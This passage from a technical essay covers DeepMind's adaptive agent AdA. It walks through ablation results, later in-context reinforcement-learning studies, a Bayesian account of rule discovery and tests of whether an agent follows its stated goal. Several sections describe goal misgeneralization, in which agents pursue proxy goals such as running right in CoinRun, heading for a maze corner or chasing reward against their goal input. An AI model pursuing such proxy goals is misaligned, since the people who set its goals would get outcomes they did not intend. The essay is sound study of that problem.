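| Plain recurrent memory instead of a Transformer | The agent failed to adapt; adding attention to the recurrent network recovered most of the Transformer's performance |
| Random choice of training tasks | Much worse than PLR or no-op filtering, in the first trial as well as later ones |
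| Pool of 200 million tasks instead of 25 billion | Lower scores, with a greater loss for the larger of two models |
| No teacher | A model of 533 million weights did worse than one of 76 million; with a teacher, it did clearly better |

The team trained each version only once. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained a 76-million-weight agent five times from different random starting points. The standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, considerably smaller than the differences in the table. The versions differ from the main agent in size and length of training, so their scores are comparable only within each experiment.

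The larger task pool probably helped because it had a wider range of worlds and rules, not because it had more tasks. It combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules, while the smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 sets. Both agents in that comparison trained for 25 billion steps. Each task that no-op filtering selects runs for at least 30 trials of at least 75 steps, so neither agent can have trained on more than about 11 million tasks. That is a small part of even the smaller pool, so neither agent could have run out of new combinations.

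Another experiment suggests that variety matters. The team replaced the varied terrain with a single empty room but kept the same kinds of goals and rules. In the empty room, performance began to fall once models grew past 112 million weights, while with varied terrain it was still rising at 175 million, the largest size in that experiment. The two groups of agents had different teachers, which may account for part of the difference.

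A longer memory also helped, even when a shorter one could have held the whole episode. Apparently the network can look up a stored step directly more easily than it can recover that step from information that has passed through several layers.

After the same number of training steps, larger models adapted better, with the largest gains on the tasks where scores were lowest. Because each step takes more computation with a larger model, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also compares models at an equal total of $2 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. That was enough for 97 billion steps with the smallest model, which had 41 million weights, but only 5 billion with the largest, which had 533 million. In this comparison, the model with about 141 million weights performed best, and larger models did worse.

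Much of the larger models' extra computation went into choosing actions. The largest model used about 37 times as much computation as the smallest to choose an action, but only about four times as much to learn from one step. The team suspects that its chips handled these single-step decisions inefficiently. When it counted only the computation for learning, larger models still performed better, though by a smaller margin than at equal numbers of steps. The best model size therefore depends on the available computation and the hardware, and a more efficient implementation might favour larger models.

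### Later work on in-context reinforcement learning

Outside researchers cannot easily repeat these experiments. DeepMind's project website has videos and a summary but does not mention code or trained weights. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out that XLand is not publicly available and that five weeks of training would be too expensive for most academic laboratories.

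Nikulin and colleagues built an open substitute for XLand 2.0, a flat grid world with production rules, distractors and dead ends. It comes with sets of up to three million different tasks and runs at tens of millions of steps per second on several processors. They hid the goal as well as the rules, so the agent had more to work out than AdA does. Objects also start each trial in new positions, so an agent cannot improve just by remembering where they were. Their agent, which used a recurrent memory, did poorly, especially on new tasks. Plain recurrent memory also failed in XLand 2.0, so this result is not evidence against AdA's method.

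Researchers have since found similar adaptation in other settings. The agents in the studies described here faced different tasks from AdA's, so their scores cannot show whether any of them adapts better than AdA. These findings make it less likely that in-context adaptation depends on some peculiarity of XLand.

The closest counterpart to AdA's training uses language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) presents ORBIT, a method that trains a language model by reinforcement learning over several attempts at the same task. The researchers tested the trained model on two kinds of task that were not in its training: mazes with unknown maps, and Mastermind, a game in which the player deduces a hidden code. Over successive attempts, it did better than models trained on single attempts.

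ORBIT's test of generalisation is stricter than AdA's. The ORBIT researchers avoided testing on new variants of the training tasks, such as a larger Minesweeper board, because success there can come from familiarity with the environment. AdA's 1,000 test tasks are such variants, since they come from the same generator as its training tasks. The rise in AdA's scores over an episode is still evidence of adaptation, but it is little evidence of how AdA would cope in a different kind of world.

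Other groups train agents on recorded experience instead of letting them practise from scratch. *XLand-100B* (2024) provides a large dataset for this. *Vintix II* (2026) describes an agent trained on more than 700 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, with another 46 tasks set aside for testing. An earlier agent of this type adapted well to its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. *Vintix II* reports a substantial improvement on unseen tasks. It covers a wider range of domains than AdA's training did, but far fewer tasks.

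In robotics, the gains on new tasks have been smaller. *VLRLA* (2026) adds in-context adaptation to a robot policy that the researchers had already trained to imitate successful behaviour. The average success rate rose by 17.6 percentage points on six tasks from training and by 7.3 points on six new ones. A rival method that received no information about rewards did worse than *VLRLA* on three of the new tasks and equally well on the other three. The researchers attribute the difference to the missing reward information. The two methods also differ in other ways, but the explanation fits what Wang and colleagues found when they removed the reward input.

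## Discovering hidden rules as Bayesian inference

In the probe task 3 Spheres Jumbled, the player needs an object that appears only when the player holds the correct one of three spheres. A hidden rule determines which sphere is correct. Each trial lasts ten seconds, long enough to reach just one sphere, so the player can only guess in the first trial. Its performance in later trials depends on what it infers from the result.

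Bayesian inference sets the standard here. The player starts with a prior, which gives each possible rule $r$ a probability $p(r)$ before any evidence comes in. As it acts and observes, it builds up a history $h$ and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$p(r \mid h) = \frac{p(r)\, p(h \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(r')\, p(h \mid r')}.$$

Here $p(h \mid r)$ is the probability of those results if $r$ were true, given what the player did. The revised probabilities, $p(r \mid h)$, are the posterior. If the three spheres start out equally likely to be the right one, each has probability 1/3. When the player holds sphere A and nothing appears, A's probability drops to zero, and B's and C's rise to 1/2 each.

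An ideal learner repeats a success and never retries a sphere that failed. By the second trial it has found the right sphere with probability 1/3, and otherwise it guesses between the remaining two, so its chance of success is $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$. By the third trial it always succeeds. A player that forgets everything between trials succeeds with probability 1/3 each time.

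| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Forgetful player | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Another probe task, Two Doors, works the same way. The goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one of them. An ideal learner succeeds half the time in the first trial and always in the second.

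These figures assume the player knows that exactly one sphere works and that the player has to hold it. AdA gets no such information. A failed attempt could also mean that two of the spheres have to touch, so AdA's prior has to cover many more than three possibilities.

### How an ideal agent chooses

An agent is Bayes-optimal if no other policy earns more reward on average over the tasks in its prior. At each step, it takes the action

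$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_r p(r \mid h)\; Q(h, a;\, r, g),$$

where $r$ now stands for a complete set of hidden rules and $g$ for the goal. $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect for goal $g$ if $r$ is true, it takes action $a$ now, and it then carries on with its own best policy.

That policy still has to work without knowing $r$. If $Q$ were instead calculated as though the agent would learn the true rules right after its next action, the agent would have no reason to give up reward to discover them. The correct $Q$ includes the benefit of better-informed choices later, so the formula needs no separate exploration bonus.

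The formula also limits exploration to what serves the goal. In the probe task Don't Act, the player earns reward from the start, but lifting or touching either of the two objects destroys that object and makes further reward impossible. An ideal agent that thought this likely would leave the objects alone and never learn the exact rules.

In this form, the agent uses the posterior to predict which actions lead to which outcomes, and the goal input $g$ specifies which outcomes earn reward. If experience changes only the posterior, the agent gets better at reaching its stated goal as it learns more.

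However, a trained network need not represent the rules and the goal separately. Training rewards AdA for its actions, so any internal arrangement that produces the same actions earns the same reward. For example, a network might follow the useful chain and pick up whatever object it finally produces. When the goal is to hold that object, this habit leads to the same actions as following the goal, but it involves no separate representation of the rules or the goal.

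Even an ideal agent would use the goal to infer the hidden rules as well as to choose an outcome. If it has to hold a black cube and finds none in the world, it can infer that some hidden rule probably creates one, because the task generator builds its rules around the goal. The history $h$ includes the goal entry, so $g$ affects both the posterior and $Q$. A network trained on such tasks would probably benefit from mixing information about the goal with information about the rules.

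### Identical starts

The four Same Signature tasks show why the posterior has to come from experience. The tasks look identical at the first step, so AdA's probabilities for its first action must be the same in all four. Any systematic difference in its later behaviour has to come from what happens after it acts.

Suppose a player knows the four tasks and considers them equally likely. If one reaction immediately creates the goal object, the player can rule out Three Steps, which requires three reactions. If the new object then vanishes along with a black sphere, the task must be Destroy to Protect, and in the next trial the player should get rid of the sphere first. If a reaction leaves the world unsolvable, Two Dead Ends becomes more likely, and the player should avoid that reaction in the next trial.

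AdA doesn't have this list of four, but it explores in a similar way. In Match Colours, according to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, it tries different objects until it finds the rule it needs. Unlike exact Bayesian inference, which keeps all the evidence, AdA tends to remember only some of the rules on tasks that need three or more, such as Three Steps, even after a demonstration.

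The goal is the same in all four tasks, so they test only whether AdA responds to different rules. An agent that had learned to make and collect yellow cubes regardless of its instructions could do equally well on them.

### Why training should produce Bayesian behaviour

The way meta-reinforcement learning samples tasks gives reason to expect Bayesian behaviour from AdA, even though its network contains no explicit prior and never applies Bayes' rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) explains the argument using the simpler problem of prediction.

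Imagine that training repeatedly picks a hidden coin with probability $p(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is its bias, and generates a series of tosses. The network has to predict each toss from the previous ones, and it pays a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. It never sees $\theta$. To minimise its average penalty, it has to weight the predictions of all possible coins by how well they fit the tosses so far:

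$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

This is the Bayesian prediction. The prior is how often each coin appears in training, though nobody has to write it down. The network learns during training how to respond to each history, so its weights don't need to change for a new coin.

If all biases are equally likely, the correct probability of heads after $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails is

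$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2}.$$

The order of the tosses does not matter, so the network only needs to store the counts of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on runs of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The states formed a lattice much like the one the two counts would produce, in which heads followed by tails led to roughly the same point as tails followed by heads.

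The argument holds only if the true process is among those sampled in training, the network can represent the ideal solution, and training finds that solution. Ortega and colleagues note that for histories unlike any in training, the result depends on how well the network generalises.

Acting is harder than predicting because the agent's choices determine what it observes. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent for this. One is to train it directly for reward, which in the ideal case leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour. The other is to train it to predict the actions of experts that know the true task. The resulting agent in effect draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true, a strategy known as Thompson sampling. This strategy explores, but it does not weigh the reward lost by experimenting against the reward that the information might bring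 later.

In 3 Spheres Jumbled, both strategies succeed with probabilities 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A perfect record on that task would show that an agent remembers and uses its results, but not that it plans its exploration as a Bayes-optimal agent would.

### Comparing trained networks with the ideal

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on problems simple enough to solve exactly. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps. For the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the exact Bayesian solution the same observations and measured how far apart their predictions were. For the bandits, where several policies can be equally good, they compared rewards instead.

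The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal solution. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on that solution. In the episodes that Mikulik and colleagues illustrate, the networks behaved sensibly for 30 steps after training on only 20.

Matching behaviour could still come from different internal workings, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memory states. They trained a small network to translate each state of the exact Bayesian agent into a state of the trained agent, and another to translate in the opposite direction. If both agents keep track of the same information, a translated state should lead to the same prediction or action as the original. They found that it approximately did. Untrained networks did not have a similar computational structure, but the distance between translated and actual states was often no larger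 for them than for trained networks, so comparing outputs is more informative than measuring this distance.

This is good evidence that the training method can produce Bayesian agents, but the problems were tiny. On some longer bandit problems, Wang's and Duan's networks did worse than the Gittins method. Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy for XLand, so AdA can't be compared with it directly. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* says only that policies trained this way "can converge to Bayes-optimal behaviour".

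Designers can also build the inference into the agent. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) is one example, and *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys this line of work. In one version, the designer gives the training procedure a true description $c$ of each task. Part of the agent learns to predict $c$ from experience, and the policy receives the prediction $\hat c$ as an input. After training, the agent no longer needs the true description. This makes a difficult meta-learning problem more like ordinary training on many known tasks, and it gives exploration the clear purpose of reducing uncertainty about $c$.

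In XLand, $c$ could be the full list of production rules, which the simulator always knows. Researchers could then compare the agent's beliefs about the rules with the actual rules. AdA has no component that predicts $c$, so any beliefs about the rules are spread through its memory in a form that nobody has decoded. But even an explicit prediction of the rules would not guarantee that the agent pursues the goal, since the policy that receives $\hat c$ could still ignore $g$.

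### The missing effect of extra trials

A Bayes-optimal agent should sometimes behave differently when it has more trials ahead. Suppose it knows a route to the goal that earns 5 points per trial. It could instead spend the first trial testing an unfamiliar pair of objects. The test earns no points, but it has an even chance of revealing a shortcut worth 12 points in every later trial. The agent should take the known route if there is only one trial, but with eight trials, testing first earns an average of $7 \times (0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 5) = 59.5$ points, against 40 for always taking the known route. The agent's first-trial score should therefore fall from 5 to 0 when the episode is extended from one trial to eight.

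AdA's first-trial scores hardly differ between one-trial and eight-trial episodes, so they show no such fall. According to an appendix to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, this holds for held-out test tasks from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring.

The Adaptive Agents Team suggests that this may already be the best policy. That is true for 3 Spheres Jumbled and Two Doors, where every guess is equally promising and nothing is lost by choosing one over another. It may also be true for many generated tasks, since trying to reach the goal is often the best way to discover the rules.

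The example also shows how discounting could have made AdA short-sighted, which is the team's other explanation. If a reward one trial ahead keeps only 22% of its weight, testing for the shortcut first would earn a discounted total of about 2.4 points even with unlimited trials, against 6.4 for the known route. An agent that ignored the shortcut would then be Bayes-optimal for the discounted reward it was trained on, but not for the undiscounted total that a user might care about.

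Thompson sampling would also fit the result, because it does not depend on how many trials remain. The team does not discuss this possibility, and AdA's training for reward gives no particular reason to expect it. But the same first-trial scores could come from an ideal planner on easy tasks, a short-sighted planner, or an agent that does not plan its exploration. To distinguish them, researchers would need tasks like the one with the shortcut, where they know how much reward an agent loses and gains by exploring early.

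### When the prior is wrong

Bayes-optimal behaviour is optimal only on average over the prior. Suppose an agent in 3 Spheres Jumbled has come to assign probabilities of 0.6 to sphere A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C. It tries them in that order, so if C is the right one, it fails twice before it succeeds.

If the three spheres are in fact equally likely, this agent still succeeds with average probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because any order of trying them is as good as another. An average score would therefore not reveal its prejudice, even though its failures now fall mainly on the tasks where C is right.

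A skewed prior does more damage when evidence is uncertain. Suppose the agent assigns even the right sphere a one-in-ten chance of failing, and starts with probabilities of 0.98 for A and 0.01 each for B and C. Each failure with A divides the odds of A over B by ten, from 98 to 1, to 9.8 to 1, to 0.98 to 1, so the agent tries A twice before it switches.

Suppose instead that the agent gives the true rule no weight at all, assigning 1/2 each to A and B and zero to C, when C is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of evidence can raise C above zero. If the agent still allows for the right sphere failing one time in ten, it alternates between A and B forever. If it believes that the right sphere never fails, one failure with each leaves every rule with a probability of zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

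Ortega and colleagues state a bound for prediction that reflects the same distinction. Over any series of observations, the Bayesian predictor's total penalty exceeds that of a predictor who knows the true process, $\theta^*$, by at most $\log \frac{1}{p(\theta^*)}$, where $p(\theta^*)$ is the prior probability of $\theta^*$. With a prior of one in a thousand, the excess is at most about ten bits, however long the series. The bound grows without limit as $p(\theta^*)$ approaches zero.

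An agent that acts is less protected against a wrong belief, because it may never collect the evidence that would correct that belief. In Crafting Tree, Hidden Shortcut, a player who thinks a shortcut is very unlikely can follow the visible route in every trial. The player will succeed each time and see nothing that contradicts this belief.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) takes up this problem for agents that make decisions. A basic limit on the average cost follows from the definitions alone. Let $p$ be the true distribution of tasks and $q$ the agent's prior, and let $\varepsilon$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Write $V_p(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under $p$, and let the reward in an episode lie between 0 and $B$. Changing the distribution from $p$ to $q$ can change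 a policy's average reward by at most $B\varepsilon$. So if $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ are the best policies under each distribution,

$$V_p(\pi_q) \;\ge\; V_q(\pi_q) - B\varepsilon \;\ge\; V_q(\pi_p) - B\varepsilon \;\ge\; V_p(\pi_p) - 2B\varepsilon.$$

A slightly wrong prior therefore reduces average success only slightly, but it can make the agent fail every trial of a particular task. Suppose that C is right in only 1% of tasks and the agent gives it no weight, dividing that 1% equally between A and B. Then $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the average loss over three trials is at most 0.06 successes, but the agent never succeeds in the tasks where C is right.

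### What AdA's training leads it to expect

AdA's prior comes from the tasks it trained on. The curriculum selects these tasks, so they are not a representative sample of the generator's tasks, and the ideal policy for them may differ somewhat from the ideal policy for the test tasks. Judging by the scores, more useful practice helped AdA far more than any such mismatch hurt it.

The probe tasks Crafting Pyramid and Small Workstation require chains of seven and five rules, but the generator's useful chains have at most four. An exact Bayesian agent with the generator as its prior would therefore give both tasks a probability of zero. AdA can still solve Small Workstation when all the rules are visible, although it does not have to infer anything in that case.

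*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* notes that AdA adapts to held-out tasks that had zero probability in training. A network learns regularities, such as the fact that bringing objects together can transform them, and applies them to new combinations, rather than storing a list of tasks with a probability for each. AdA's ability to adapt to a task depends on whether the task follows these regularities, not on whether it appeared in training.

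The vast majority of XLand tasks require the player to lift objects, but in Push, Don't Lift, two hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts. To solve the task, the player has to realise that it can push the cubes into place with its body.

For an agent with a flexible prior, a single lost cube would be strong evidence that lifting destroys cubes. But the cube might also have vanished because it was too close to another object or because the player came near it. An agent that had nearly always lifted things safely might favour one of these explanations and lift the next cube too. Each mistake destroys an object, so the agent may have to wait for the next trial to test another idea.

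The agent needs more than a correct belief. It also has to push objects accurately, which it has seldom had to do. A low score on this task could therefore mean that the agent keeps believing lifting is safe, doesn't think of pushing, or pushes inaccurately. Spacer Tool adds another difficulty because the player has to push with another object.

A second version of Push, Don't Lift adds many distractors. The team notes that these make exploration much harder for a player that ignores the objects named in its goal. If a player uses the goal to decide which objects to test, its performance should drop much less. Comparing the two versions could therefore show whether the goal input guides an agent's exploration as well as its final choice of outcome.

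### Telling a false belief from a wrong goal

An agent that lifts and destroys one cube after another in Push, Don't Lift might want to destroy cubes, or it might want to bring them together and wrongly believe it can carry them. In the formula for the ideal choice, the action depends on both the posterior and the goal, so an agent with the right goal and a false posterior can act exactly like one with the wrong goal and a true posterior.

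The behavior of the agent that alternates between spheres A and B is just as ambiguous. It may be trying to create the goal object and have ruled out C from the start, or it may like holding A and B and not care about the goal object. More trials of the same kind will not distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that the agent will keep ignoring C.

The most useful test is to show the agent the true rule and observe what it does next. In XLand, a designer can easily do this by removing the mask, so that the agent sees that holding C creates the goal object, while leaving the goal and the world unchanged. If the agent had the right goal but a false belief about the rule, it should now go to C, whereas an agent whose goal was A or B should carry on as before.

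Another test removes the need for rules by placing the goal object itself within reach, next to A and B. An agent that wants the goal object should take it, whatever it believes about C. The two tests together also help to identify a lack of skill:

| Source of the failure | The agent sees the true rule | The goal object is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the rules | It goes to C | It takes the goal object |
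| Wrong goal | It keeps going to A or B | It goes to A or B |
| Lack of skill | It tries to use C but fails | It takes the goal object if it can |

Each test has a weakness. An agent that has not learned to use the visible rules will ignore the new information and appear to have the wrong goal. Placing the goal object nearby changes what the agent sees, which might trigger a habit unrelated to the stated goal. An agent that passes only one of the tests should be examined further.

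Improvement over several trials is weaker evidence. An agent with a false belief should correct it as failures accumulate, provided it has some doubt, while an agent with a fixed wrong goal should keep pursuing it. But a false belief will also persist if the agent gives the truth zero probability, and an agent can change its goal within an episode if it treats reward as evidence about what it is meant to do.

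In CoinRun, the coin was in view, so a mistaken belief about its location would not explain the agent's behaviour well. Hidden rules make such cases harder to judge, because an agent that has not yet found out what the right object does can reasonably ignore it.

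## When a stated goal decides what an agent does

To find out whether AdA follows its goal input, one needs a world in which it can reach either of two outcomes and has to choose. A small change to Wrong Pair Disappears would provide one. Suppose that its second rule, instead of destroying objects, creates a yellow cube:

1. touching(black sphere, yellow pyramid) → black cube
2. touching(purple sphere, yellow pyramid) → yellow cube

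There is only one yellow pyramid, so the player can make only one cube per trial. If someone changes the goal input from "hold a black cube" to "hold a yellow cube" and keeps the world and the rules the same, an agent that follows its goal should make the yellow cube instead.

### A definition and three tests

A goal input is decisive if it settles which outcome the agent pursues. To put this exactly, let $s$ stand for everything else that could affect the agent's behaviour, including the world, the rules and the contents of its memory. Let $q(y \mid g, s)$ be the probability that the agent pursues outcome $y$ when its goal input is $g$. For two goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ that the agent is able to reach in $s$, the goal input is decisive if

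$$q(g_1 \mid g_1, s) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{and} \quad q(g_2 \mid g_2, s) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance for lapses, such as 0.05.

An agent that always makes black cubes meets one of these conditions and fails the other, so a test has to include both goals. A goal input can also influence behaviour without deciding it. For example, an agent might make the black cube 95% of the time when its goal is black and still make it 85% of the time when its goal is yellow. The definition refers to what the agent pursues, so an agent that carries the right sphere towards the pyramid but drops it off a ledge has still followed its goal.

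The simplest test is to run the task once with each goal, set from the start, with the agent's memory empty both times. The result is easiest to interpret if the rules are visible, because the agent's first choice of sphere then shows which cube it is after. The agent has received no reward by that point, so any systematic difference between the two runs must come from the goal input.

A harder test is to change the goal mid-episode. The agent spends several trials on the black cube and discovers both rules. Then the goal input and the reward both switch to the yellow cube, while the rules and the agent's memory stay the same. If the goal input decides what the agent does, it should make the yellow cube in the next trial, before it has ever been rewarded for doing so. AdA's goal never changed within a training episode, so its training did not penalise a policy that used the goal only at the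 start and then repeated whatever had worked.

In the last test, the goal input specifies the black cube, but the simulator rewards the agent for the yellow one. If the goal input decides what the agent does, the agent would keep making black cubes without any reward. Whether a user would want this depends on whether the goal or the reward is mistaken.

Here is how four kinds of agent would behave in the world with two cubes:

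| How the agent chooses | Swap at the start | Swap in mid-episode | Goal against reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the goal input | Makes the stated cube | Switches at once | Makes the stated cube |
| Reads the goal once, then repeats what worked | Makes the stated cube | Keeps making the old cube until it stops paying | Starts with the stated cube, then looks for reward |
| Ignores the goal input and looks for reward | Guesses, then makes the rewarded cube | Keeps making the old cube until it stops paying | Makes the rewarded cube |
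| Always prefers black cubes | Makes the black cube | Makes the black cube | Makes the black cube |

The AdA experiments include at most the first of these tests, and only in one pair of probe tasks that have the same layout but goals that specify cubes of different colours.

### Why varied goals should make the goal input decisive

AdA's training gives some reason to expect a decisive goal input. The argument has three premises:

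1. The same worlds occur in training with many different goals.
2. A policy that ignores the goal therefore loses reward.
3. Training removes policies that lose reward.

Suppose a room has a black cube on the left and a yellow cube on the right, a trial leaves time to reach only one, and holding the correct one earns 10 points. If each cube is the goal in half of the training tasks, a policy that uses the goal averages 10 points, while one that ignores it averages 5. With ten cubes and ten equally common goals, the policy that ignores the goal averages only 1 point.

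Ignoring the goal lowers the score less when the agent seldom has to choose. If 98% of the rooms contain only the cube that the goal names, a policy that ignores the goal chooses wrongly in half of the remaining 2% and averages 9.9 points. A training run that gets within 1% of the best possible score could end with either this policy or one that follows the goal.

AdA's training appears to satisfy the first premise for terrain. If each task ran for 30 trials of the shortest length, the 100 billion training steps would cover about 44 million tasks, or roughly 890 for each of the 50,000 worlds. The true figure must be lower, since trials can be longer and PLR repeats tasks, but even 100 tasks per world would pair each terrain with dozens of goals.

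The second premise is less secure for AdA than for an agent without memory, because AdA can use rewards to work out a goal it ignored. In the room with two cubes, it could pick one at random, notice whether it was rewarded, and choose correctly from then on. Over six trials, it would average 55 points, against 60 for an agent that reads the goal. Ignoring the goal would therefore lower its reward by only 8%, compared with 50% for an agent that cannot remember. Discounting raises AdA's loss to about 39% with 20-second trials, because later rewards count for much less. The loss also grows with the number of possible goals. With ten cubes in the room, an agent that ignored its goal could spend the whole episode searching.

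The third premise holds only approximately. AdA's performance was still improving when training stopped, so training had not yet removed every policy that loses reward. And training can only penalise mistakes in situations it includes.

### What the ability to adapt adds

Hidden rules support a separate argument about means rather than goals. In CoinRun, running right was a means of reaching the coin, and the agent kept running right after the coin had moved. An agent can learn such a habit when the same means works throughout training. In XLand, the rules change from task to task. Bringing a black sphere to a yellow pyramid may create the goal object in one task, destroy something useful in another and do nothing in a third. No combination of objects stays useful long enough to become a habit. If one route fails, AdA can look for another.

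However, some actions are useful in nearly every XLand task, such as lifting objects and perhaps picking up whatever a reaction produces. An agent could come to do these things for their own sake.

The ability to find new means can also help an agent pursue any goal, not just the stated one. In the world with two cubes, an agent that always prefers yellow cubes would use its experience to make yellow cubes more reliably. Adaptation removes one source of wrong goals, habits tied to particular rules, but before any reward arrives, the agent can tell which cube to make only from the goal input.

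### How the task generator could give the goal away

The argument from varied goals works only if the agent cannot guess its goal from the objects and rules around it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes how XLand's generator builds each task's rules and objects around the goal, which may make the goal easy to guess.

In the earlier made-up task, whose two-step chain ends in a black cube, an agent that can see the rules can work out that the cube matters without consulting its goal. The cube is absent at the start, one rule creates it, and no rule uses it up. Even if the rules are hidden, a new kind of object that appears after a reaction is probably a step towards the goal, because dead-end rules produce only distractors. An agent could therefore keep combining new objects until nothing more happens and then hold the last one.

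This shortcut is an inference from the published procedure. DeepMind's team does not report whether AdA uses it.

The shortcut would reveal the objects in the goal but not the relation between them. After an agent has made two cubes, the goal could still be to bring them together or to keep them apart. If all seven predicates are equally likely, knowing the objects reduces the uncertainty about the goal from about 10 bits to about 2.8. One behaviour can also satisfy several goals. For example, an agent that holds a cube in front of itself meets both the goal of holding it and the goal of seeing it. In generated tasks, AdA therefore has more to gain from using the part of its goal input that encodes the relation than the part that encodes shapes and colours.

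Robotics researchers have calculated how little a policy can lose by ignoring a predictable instruction. Let $v$ be what a robot sees, $\ell$ its instruction, and $a$ the action that a demonstrator took. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) both derive the bound

$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;=\; I(a; \ell \mid v) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the robot has seen the scene. This information can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after the robot sees the scene. If the scene almost determines the instruction, $\varepsilon$ is small, and a policy that ignores the instruction can imitate the demonstrations almost as well as one that uses it.

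The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction and still do almost as well, but it doesn't show that a network will learn to ignore it. *APT* argues that a network will, because a policy that doesn't use the instruction is simpler and gradient descent is biased towards simpler policies. AdA learns from reward instead of demonstrations, so the formula does not apply to it directly, but a predictable goal would similarly weaken its incentive to use the goal input.

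In practice, a policy without instructions can also perform almost as well as one with them. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot policy trained without any instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of its attempts, averaged over 24 simulated tasks, while a comparable policy with instructions succeeded in 47.8%.

### How rare can conflicts between goals be?

A training set may contain some tasks that expose a wrong goal, but too few to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. It distinguishes the true goal, which training rewards, from a proxy goal, which leads to similar behaviour in most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones. In the main example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner.

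Each maze is a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return on the true goal more than $C$ below the best possible. The return is the discounted total reward, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns no reward on the true goal.

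Ordinary training maximises the average return. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing, that this share rises to $\beta$ in deployment, and that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could find a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return in deployment. Such a policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the allowed $\varepsilon$.

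For example, suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, with $C = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. A mouse that always heads for the corner would lose at most 0.01 in training, but more than 0.5 if all later levels were distinguishing. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it occurs depends on which nearly optimal policy training finds.

Their remedy is to train for the worst case. An adversary chooses a distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy $\pi$ has the greatest expected regret $G$, and training tries to make this maximum as small as possible:

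$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; G(\pi; \Lambda).$$

If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. When a policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level, so any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were originally. This result, their second theorem, requires an adversary that can find or create distinguishing levels, and a reward that is correct in them.

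### Hidden rules and unavoidable regret

The guarantee is weaker when a policy cannot observe everything about the level. In a single trial of 3 Spheres Jumbled, an agent can only guess which sphere is correct. If success is worth 1, it has an expected regret of at least 2/3, whatever its policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the possible shortfall in use then grows from $\varepsilon$ to

$$\varepsilon + \Big(\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi; \Lambda) \;-\; \min_\pi G(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{use}})\Big).$$

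The term in brackets is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that no policy can avoid in actual use.

Suppose that guessing between spheres is the worst case, so the first quantity is 2/3, but that the agent is actually used with a black and a yellow cube in plain view, where it can avoid all regret. The guarantee then allows a policy to lose up to two-thirds of the available reward by going to the wrong cube. Minimax training does not reward correcting this mistake, because doing so would not improve the policy's worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refined objective as a possible fix, which keeps reducing regret in other cases once the worst case can't be improved.

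### Experiments in three mazes

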